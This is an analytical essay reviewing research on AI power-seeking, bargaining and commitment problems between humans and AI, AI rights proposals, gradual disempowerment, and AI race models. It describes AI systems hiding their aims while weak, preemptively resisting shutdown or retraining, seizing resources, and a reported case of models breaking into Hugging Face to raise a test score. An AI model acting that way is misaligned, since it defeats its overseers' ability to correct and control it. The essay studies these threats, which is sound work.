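Training with rewards shapes how an AI system makes decisions but does not necessarily make reward its goal, as Turner argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). Later work on power-seeking relaxes the assumption that agents behave optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the power-seeking result to many imperfect decision procedures, provided that changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. In *Power-Seeking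 Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramár suppose that training leaves an agent with one of the many goals consistent with its past rewards. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

Philosophers have questioned how much danger such results imply. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) considers agents with randomly chosen desires and finds that rationality favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires and keep more choices open later. It finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or self-improvement. David Thorstad, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), argues that the leading theorems fail to establish that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. An agent can keep its own options open without taking away anyone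 else's, for example by saving money. The danger depends most on which goals training produces, which cannot be determined from a theorem about shuffled rewards.

Using the theorem as evidence about AI developers would also be a mistake, as would using developers' ambitions as evidence about their models. A developer who loves capability may train a model that does not seek more of it, and a cautious developer may train one that seeks resources to finish a routine task. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face sought access as a means to a test score, which fits instrumental convergence. Nothing in the case suggests that they valued capability for itself, and a single incident cannot show how common such behaviour is.

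### When a measure replaces what it measured

The argument from target substitution is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target.

1. A measure tracks something valuable only while the usual ways of raising the measure also produce the valuable thing.
2. People who pursue the measure as a goal have a reason to use any method that raises it, including methods that skip the valuable thing.
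3. Greater capability makes more of those methods available.
4. Therefore, the measure can rise while the valuable thing stays the same or declines.

Mathematics provided a large-scale example in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million Millennium Prize. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, issued a declaration, posted by Tao (2026) as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It objects to AI companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark, because "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

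According to the declaration, a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. Supervisors also gave students problems to develop their skills. An AI system can produce the solution without the rest of this process. The signatories say that companies often announce results too quickly to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work, and they fear that a flood of results could damage the field that produced the problems.

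Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had been optimistic about AI and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao now describes companies as racing to build powerful AI "regardless of their actual value to society". According to Leiden University's summary (2026), mathematicians had already warned in June's Leiden Declaration that they could lose control of their subject's research agenda if commercial interests set its direction.

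Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, welcomes the results in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb fully. Finding longitude was once a celebrated scientific problem, but nobody regrets that satellite navigation has made it easy. The comparison works for people who want an answer, as sailors do. An engineer who needs to know whether a theorem is true loses nothing if a machine proves it, but someone who wanted to learn why it is true still has that work to do.

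Mathematicians do not all want the same thing, however. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers agrees that the field faces a crisis but objects to treating understanding as everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, but others value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and did not sign, most enjoys solving hard problems and being the first to do it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). For someone like him, solving the problem is a goal in itself, so when AI takes away the chance to be first, the loss is real but it is not target substitution.

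The economist Joshua Gans suggests that mathematicians have themselves to blame. *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026) notes that they chose the Millennium problems, attached large prizes to them and never said that the solver had to be human. They wrote no letter of regret when Grigori Perelman solved one of the seven, and students can still practise on problems that others have solved. Gans is right about the prizes, but Perelman's case supports his argument less well. Other mathematicians spent years working through that proof and learned new methods from it, so the solution still led to understanding. This is harder to achieve when solutions arrive in bulk. By 21 September, one model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

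M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, also complains in *Proofs and Prompts* that universities rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they published long before AI arrived, so it is odd to blame machines for being good at producing them. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, likewise traces the problem to the field's own habits. If the aim were only to prove theorems, a computer could start from the axioms and apply the rules of deduction forever, regardless of what the results meant. Litt thinks the basic issue is the technology, not the companies' conduct, and expects mathematicians to be needed more than ever if people still value human understanding. These replies support the argument's first premise, but they also suggest that restraint by AI companies would not be enough, because universities would still be rewarding the wrong thing.

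OpenAI has since accepted part of the criticism. In October it released hundreds of AI-written manuscripts. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of OpenAI's paid services, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, so AI can easily produce proofs faster than people can absorb them. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said that the company had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand three new results. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, which funds research, also committed $15 million in money and resources to help mathematicians evaluate AI-produced work, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI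 cares about more than the headline, though it may also want to repair its reputation.

How well mathematics does may depend on what people count as progress. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, contrasts a "checklist" model, in which the field advances by proving a list of major problems, with one in which progress is open-ended and depends partly on human purposes and experience. The checklist suits an AI company because a solved problem shows that its system is capable, even if the checklist fails as a measure of progress for mathematicians. Doğan responds "Well, of course" to the charge that companies and mathematicians have different goals.

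For this reason the declaration is poor evidence that AI systems have the wrong goals, despite the word "misalignment" in its title. The signatories disagree with the people who direct the systems, and OpenAI's model solved the problem its operators had set. The Hugging Face break-in was a different sort of failure, because the models did something their operators had not asked for. Better training might prevent another such break-in, but a perfectly obedient model would still produce proofs as fast as its owners asked for them.

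## Can humans and AI keep an agreement while power shifts?

A bargain between an AI system and its operators could break down because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later, even if both sides prefer the bargain to a fight. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. They have studied it between states, which have no court above them to enforce a treaty.

### Why a bargain that suits both sides can fail

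War is destructive, so states that fight end up with less to divide. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that under very broad conditions some settlement therefore exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. Private information is one reason rational leaders can fail to reach it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan's leaders knew more about their own forces, but Fearon points out that they could not simply announce how good those forces were, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them.

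The other obstacle is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when each side knows everything about the other. Suppose two sides must divide a pie worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and one side is strong but weakening. A fight now would settle both divisions. The weakening side would get a share p of each pie, where p measures its present strength, minus 0.1 per pie lost in the fighting. If p is 0.9, fighting is worth 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 to that side.

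If the weakening side waits, it can get at most the whole pie this year, worth 1. Next year its rival will offer only enough to prevent a fight, which is the new value of p minus 0.1. If p falls to 0.3, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, less than fighting now would bring, so the weakening side fights now. If p falls only to 0.8, waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, and the agreement holds.

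The rising side can't credibly promise the declining side more than 0.4 next year. With p at 0.3, the rising side could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep a promise that left it with less. Even with the full 0.4, waiting is worth 1.4 to the declining side, less than the 1.6 it would get by fighting now.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition under which agreement fails:

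δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and weakening sides could each secure by fighting, B is the value of everything still to be divided, and δ is the discount factor. The left-hand side is the power shift in one period, and the right-hand side is the surplus the two would save by not fighting. In the example, with no discounting, the surplus is 2 − (0 + 1.6) = 0.4. The rising side would get nothing by fighting this year. By fighting next year, it would get 0.6 if p falls to 0.3, which is more than the surplus, but only 0.1 if p falls to 0.8.

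A longer future makes agreement harder, because one period's pie cannot make up for many periods of weakness. Powell restates a model of Fearon's in which two sides divide a pie in every period forever, their relative strength shifts once, and fighting destroys a fraction d of the total. If both sides care enough about the future, agreement fails when the shift in the chance of winning, Δ, satisfies Δ(1 − d) > d. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the pie, agreement fails when the shift exceeds 25 percentage points.

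States sometimes bargain over a source of strength, such as high ground. Each concession then weakens the side that makes it and invites another demand. Fearon found that this need not lead to war as long as small concessions cause only small changes in strength, because at each step the side giving ground does no worse by conceding than by fighting. In Powell's version of the model, war becomes certain only if a concession causes a large, sudden jump in strength, of at least d/(1 − d).

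### When AI is the rising side

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies this theory to AI systems with roughly human abilities and goals that conflict with people's. He expects AI to gain power relative to humans because models improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and AI may come to improve itself. Sudden abilities and self-improvement are the most dangerous because they could cause a large, rapid shift in power. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent such a shift.

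People might carry out a preventive attack on an AI system without violence, by shutting it down or retraining it. The AI would usually have more reason to wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that rising states in Fearon's and Powell's models keep the peace so that their power can grow. A misaligned AI would have the same reason to hide its aims while it was weak. But Monteiro and Debs point out that some rising states, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War, have started wars. An AI might also act first if it expected people to shut it down.

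Goldstein thinks bargains over self-improvement and off-switches would be especially hard to strike because they are bargains over power itself. Any deal that let an AI improve itself a little would shift power a little, so Goldstein sees no obvious compromise. This seems too pessimistic, given Fearon's result about small concessions. If an AI improved only in small, measurable steps, people might never have a good reason to attack it. However, developers cannot easily guarantee small steps when abilities appear suddenly, and people cannot tell from test scores who would win a conflict.

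Unlike most states facing a rival, humans have a large say in how fast the other side grows. Goldstein therefore suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting how far AI systems can improve other AI systems. In the worked example, a cap might mean that p falls only to 0.8 instead of 0.3. A developer who treats greater capability as reason enough to act gives up this remedy. A developer who fears a rival may also give it up, because a company gains most of the profit from a stronger AI system but bears only part of the danger. Goldstein's model leaves out this incentive because it treats humanity as a single player.

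### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Law could also make peace more valuable. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Corporations already have these rights, and the proposal does not depend on whether AI is conscious. It concerns AI systems that have their own goals, can anticipate what people will do, and are strong enough to have some chance of escaping control but not to win easily.

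Salib and Goldstein begin with a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by humans includes shutting down or retraining the AI, and an attack by AI includes anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their goals. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
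| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein attribute this hostility to current law, which treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts would support the company. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have a reason to act first. Threats of punishment would not deter the AI, because it already expects to lose everything.

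The payoffs are illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other reasonable values would produce a different game, such as a stag hunt, in which each side attacks only if it expects an attack. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve, so their model does not show that conflict is likely.

A right not to be deleted would be an obvious first step, but a fragile one. Suppose people exploit an AI that obeys, and the right raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 while lowering theirs from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI would then do better to obey, since fighting back would give it only 1,000, and people would still get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave people with less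 than 3,000. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right, because every gain for the AI would be a loss for them.

Contracts differ because both sides can gain from them. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a small deal in which, for example, an AI designed a vaccine in return for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, but mutual trade is now one too and leaves both sides much better off, which makes the game a stag hunt.

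That calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally only raise the number of trades needed, but this is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000. For the total to exceed 5,000, the discount must be below 0.06% per trade. A discount that small is plausible if the two sides make thousands of trades a day, but any chance that the relationship will soon end adds to the discount.

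Trade also eases the commitment problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose that peaceful trade adds 0.5 to each year's pie in the earlier example, and that the rising side keeps all of next year's gain. If p falls to 0.3, waiting is worth 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 to the weakening side, which is better than fighting. If p falls to 0.1, waiting is worth only 1.5, and the weakening side still fights. Salib and Goldstein write that mutually beneficial rights avoid the trap of shifting power, but such rights avoid it only when the gains are large enough relative to the shift.

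The evidence that trade promotes peace is encouraging but limited. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. They also describe a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Neither tests a case in which one side is rapidly outgrowing the other. Germany was Russia's largest trading partner before 1914, yet some scholars think Germany went to war to stop Russia from becoming stronger.

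### Would the trade last?

A LessWrong commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war?* compares people facing advanced AI to ants facing humans, and says that working out how the ants might negotiate is a small part of working out how they might survive. Salib and Goldstein agree that bargaining would fail with an AI that could win while losing almost nothing and needed nothing from people. But they argue that an AI could gain by hiring people even if it were better than them at everything.

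The argument relies on comparative advantage. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should hire the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to look after its machines so that it could use every chip for something more valuable.

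This works only if people do not use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. An AI that was short of energy might prefer to seize the power stations and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark". Comparative advantage shows only that trade is better than no trade. It does not guarantee people a wage they can live on, or show that an AI would gain more by paying them than by taking what they own. For paying to be the better option, people must be able to ensure that an attack would leave the AI worse off than trade would. Salib and Goldstein suggest that even an unreliable off-switch might be enough, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI tried to take over.

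Giving AI systems rights could speed up the power shift, since an AI with money could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI dangerous enough for rights to matter would attack without them, so at worst rights would delay the conflict. They admit that a delayed conflict could be worse if the AI used the time to become unbeatable. They would therefore withhold rights to self-improvement, unsupervised copying and broad privacy, and would require AI systems to disclose how they use computing power. An AI with property would have something to lose if it broke these rules.

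The package is sensible, but the reply assumes that an AI without rights would attack. If the original game were a stag hunt, people might have kept the peace in some other way, and rights could turn a manageable AI into an unmanageable one. Enforcement would also have to work best when the AI was strongest. If people expect enforcement to fail at some point, they have a reason to attack before then, and the commitment problem returns.

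Current AI systems may also be poor partners for a long agreement because they may not have stable interests. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models deceived people or tried to preserve themselves, but in one of the main studies the models were pursuing goals from the experimenters' instructions. Such a goal may last no longer than the task. Developers can also retrain a model or run many copies of it, which makes it unclear who has promised what. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to tell one AI system from another, though they suggest that copies with identical goals could act as a single party.

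Salib and Goldstein would grant rights once AI systems could reliably use them for their own benefit, much as the law lets children cancel most contracts. Current systems sometimes make foolish bargains. For example, one customer talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. But Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late. Giving up some control over weak systems would be a sacrifice, so it would show good faith more convincingly than a promise.

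They also say that people could easily override these rights if AI did something frightening. This makes granting rights early safer for humans but less reassuring to AI. A rule that removed rights only after a serious attack would be consistent with the bargain, since an AI that kept the peace would keep its rights. But if people could remove rights whenever they became frightened, growth in AI capability alone might end the agreement.

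### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose control without anyone breaking an agreement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental progress in AI, even without hostile systems, could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the economy, culture and government. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes, and that reason would weaken if AI supplied most of both.

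*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a flowchart of one such scenario, in which widespread use of capable AI pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford basic needs. Nobody intends this result, and it comes from many systems acting together, so testing each model for dangerous behaviour would probably not reveal it. The paper concludes that much of the protection would have to come later, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

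*Why do we need social singularity?* also questions these scenarios because they assume unhindered AI progress. That assumption needs defending, since unemployed people can still vote, protest and block the construction of data centres, and a society in serious economic trouble might stop paying for new models. But the argument by Kulveit and colleagues requires only a long series of modest advances, so interruptions might delay the outcome without preventing it.

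People may also not need to work to keep their influence. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, but they own property and vote in large numbers, and governments listen closely to them. If everyone received a share of the wealth that AI produced, most people might be in a similar position. However, these countries still depend on human workers, who have their own reasons to protect pensions because they expect to retire one day. No country has tested whether votes and property would be enough for people to keep their influence if almost nobody's work were needed.

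Giving AI contract and property rights could keep the peace and still add to this problem. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless. Governments hold back because they want the trade. By the same reasoning, a government that relied on AI for most of its revenue would have to take AI's interests seriously, while people who contributed little would have only their votes to protect them.

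Kulveit and colleagues recommend limiting the growth of AI's influence and strengthening people's, which they expect to require regulation and international coordination. Slower growth in capability would help with the commitment problem, because a small shift in power gives neither side a good reason to fight. It would help less with gradual disempowerment, because people could lose most of their influence through many changes, each too small to resist.

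## Does competition make developers cut safety?

Slower growth in capability would make it easier for humans and AI to keep an agreement, but several companies set the pace separately, and each may lose customers or investors if it slows down alone. Many people fear a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its safety standards to keep up with the others. Economists and game theorists have modelled when this would happen, and researchers have run experiments in which paid participants or language models play out such a race.

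### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

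Each team values building a safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety because it would finish first anyway, so all the danger in this model comes from competition.

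Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If they all choose the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains εse/µ. But its own AI is now more dangerous if it does win, which costs it ε/n. The teams reach an equilibrium when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

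s = µ/(en)

With two teams, an e of 1 and a µ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Now suppose that each team knows its own skill but nobody else's. A skilled team can take more precautions and still expect to win, so a team with skill x chooses:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

In the example, each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, and its safety level is half its skill. The more skilled of the two teams wins. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the winner's safety level averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

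If every team knows everyone's skill, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The second-best team could win by setting its safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Challenging the leader is not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e. In the example, the gap averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is again 67%.

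The general formulas apply as long as µ is too small for the winner to reach complete safety.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster | Applies while |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 1 − µ/(en) | µ < en |
| Its own skill | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | µ < en − e + 1 |
| Everyone's skill | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | µ < e |

The next table starts from the example and changes one feature at a time.

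| Race | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ doubled to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and greater enmity (e) usually raise the danger. A higher µ lowers it, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting safety. But extra teams can make the race safer if µ is high and teams know only their own skill. When e is 0.5 and µ is 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only unskilled teams take risks and an unskilled team rarely beats four others.

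In the model, enmity (e) reflects people's reasons for wanting capability. A team that wants powerful AI to exist, whoever builds it, has an e of 0 and takes every precaution. The danger comes from teams wanting to build it themselves. However, the model assumes that every team regards a disaster as a loss, so it does not cover people who would welcome machines replacing humans.

The surprising result is that teams are always safest when none of them knows anything about its own skill or its rivals'. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this state, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Companies now learn a good deal about their own position and their rivals' from test scores and product releases.

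Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race either more or less risky. They model states racing to use a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they discover a large gap between them, but may cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a race is less risky when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except when a small lead makes victory much more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* describes this exceptional case, because in its model the highest score always wins, however narrow the lead.

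### Do more rivals make the race worse?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry shifts towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

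One of the three had earlier reached a different answer. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, argues that two competitors are the worst number. In this model, N companies each choose how loosely to restrict a technology, x. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and company i wins with probability:

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + … + x_N^α)

Here α measures how decisive a technical advantage is. If x exceeds some unknown level, the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone, so the company with the loosest restrictions determines the risk for all of them.

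Suppose that two companies are equally strong and completely safe, that α is 10, and that each values winning at only a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If one company loosened its restrictions by 10%, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 72%. It would gain even if this created a 2% chance of catastrophe. Its rival would then do the same, since matching the first company adds no further risk. Both would again have an even chance of winning, but they would now face a risk of catastrophe.

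In equilibrium, every company chooses the same level of restriction, and only the preferences of the company keenest to win determine which levels can last. If one company treats greater capability as reason enough to act, it sets the risk for everyone, so more cautious rivals that hold back lower their own chance of winning without making anyone safer.

Polborn's claim that two companies are the worst number depends on the size of the prize. For a given α, the temptation to loosen restrictions is proportional to:

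(N − 1)π / (N(N + π))

where π is the value that the keenest company places on winning, relative to its loss from a catastrophe. If π is 0.1, this comes to 0.024 with two companies and 0.016 with five. A small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are more competitors, so each has less to gain from it. But if π is 10, the figure is 0.42 with two companies and 0.53 with five. Two companies are more dangerous than three only if winning is worth less than a catastrophe would cost.

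Competition can speed up or delay the deployment of a risky technology. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may deploy AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, especially when their technologies are similar. They may also wait for a rival to deploy first, so they can learn from its experience without taking the risk themselves.

The number of companies is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a race is. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a developer with no rivals is more careful than several competing ones. The models differ on whether a fifth competitor adds to the danger created by the second.

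### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

A company may race even if it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose it would gain 10 by being first to build safe AGI, gain nothing if a rival did so, and lose 20 in a disaster, whoever caused it. If any AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, being first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival will build it anyway, losing the race is worth −0.4 × 20 = −8, and the company does better by trying to win.

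Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms behave this way once the number of firms passes a critical level. Below that level, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for each firm. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. The article suggests that this could be why some AI leaders warn of disaster and call for regulation while investing billions in development. Another possible explanation is that each leader believes their own company is safer than its rivals.

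*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which rational actors deploy AGI early despite a negative expected value. The more harmful ruin would be, the wider the gap between when rivals deploy and when society would want them to. The example above shows why a terrible outcome might not deter anyone. The loss of 20 counts equally against winning and losing, so raising it to 2,000 would leave the company just as keen to win.

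The prisoner's dilemma between two countries led to a different conclusion because each country's acceleration added to the danger. A large enough shared harm therefore gave each a reason to hold back if the other did. In the company example, disaster is equally likely whoever builds AGI and however fast they go, so slowing down doesn't reduce the risk. That assumption is convenient for a company because it removes a reason to slow down. But if its speed pushes rivals to cut corners, slowing down could make their systems safer too.

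Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine several remedies. Mergers would reduce the number of racers, and a firm that credibly committed to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too. A public project that put safety first could also encourage caution, but it would become another racer if officials began to care mainly about winning.

A cap on computing power could make catastrophe less likely in a race between many firms but more likely in a race between a few. More resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner. When only a few firms are racing, however, extra resources can also make AGI less likely to be catastrophic, because the firms use some of them for safety. Once the number of firms passes the critical level, extra resources make catastrophe more likely.

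### How much of the hurry comes from rivals?

A company might neglect safety even without a rival, because it wants revenue sooner or because other people would bear much of the harm. Gan (2026) tries to separate these causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan models three AI companies that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. Using the AI Futures Project's figures, the model assumes that development at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, a common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff would lengthen development to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

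At full speed, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A company that wanted its reward sooner and counted only its own third of the danger would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.0075 or more, so it would slow down. Gan therefore attributes the rest of the hurry to the contest for commercial leadership. Removing the contest first would close over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it would close less of the gap if the companies had already begun to count the whole danger. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

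Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and set the strength of the contest to explain that choice, rather than measuring it in real companies. The result also depends on how dangerous the work is. If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share falls to 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, the other two causes alone would lead companies to spend at least half their computing power on capability research. Companies that consider the risk small may therefore hurry even without pressure from rivals.

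The paper also suggests that protecting safety budgets would not be enough. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, up from 5%, but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. A company could fully fund its safety team and still give it too little time. Restraint by one company would also achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

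Gan finds that each company races harder when it has more competitors, if the total danger at a given level of research stays the same. If each new company adds its own danger, companies may put less into research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Complete openness would have the opposite effect. If all the companies published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research created. Gan's companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowing rivals' skill raises the danger, because a company that learns it is slightly behind can still try to take the lead. Real companies release findings late and keep some private, and published findings also help foreign rivals.

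### Paying people to race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of people to play two companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. Choosing Unsafe also earned more in the short run. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds.

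The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But winners, unlike losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect about 61 each in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version, so they did worse than two safe players only in the two riskier versions. Even in those versions, a player could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, that move carried only a 10% chance of a setback and gave the player an expected total of about 99 units.

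Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. On average, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% in both the 60% and 90% versions. Before the study, the researchers had registered a prediction that players would be more cautious at 90% than at 60%, but they found almost no difference. People who took bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the early results. It differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect.

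They then looked for patterns they had not planned to test, and found that a rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. If a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. An increase of that size would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. In a second analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

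The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and lost it when the researchers excluded players' first moves (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern reversed, and players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment better supports the idea that people copy a rival who cuts corners than the idea that falling behind makes them reckless.

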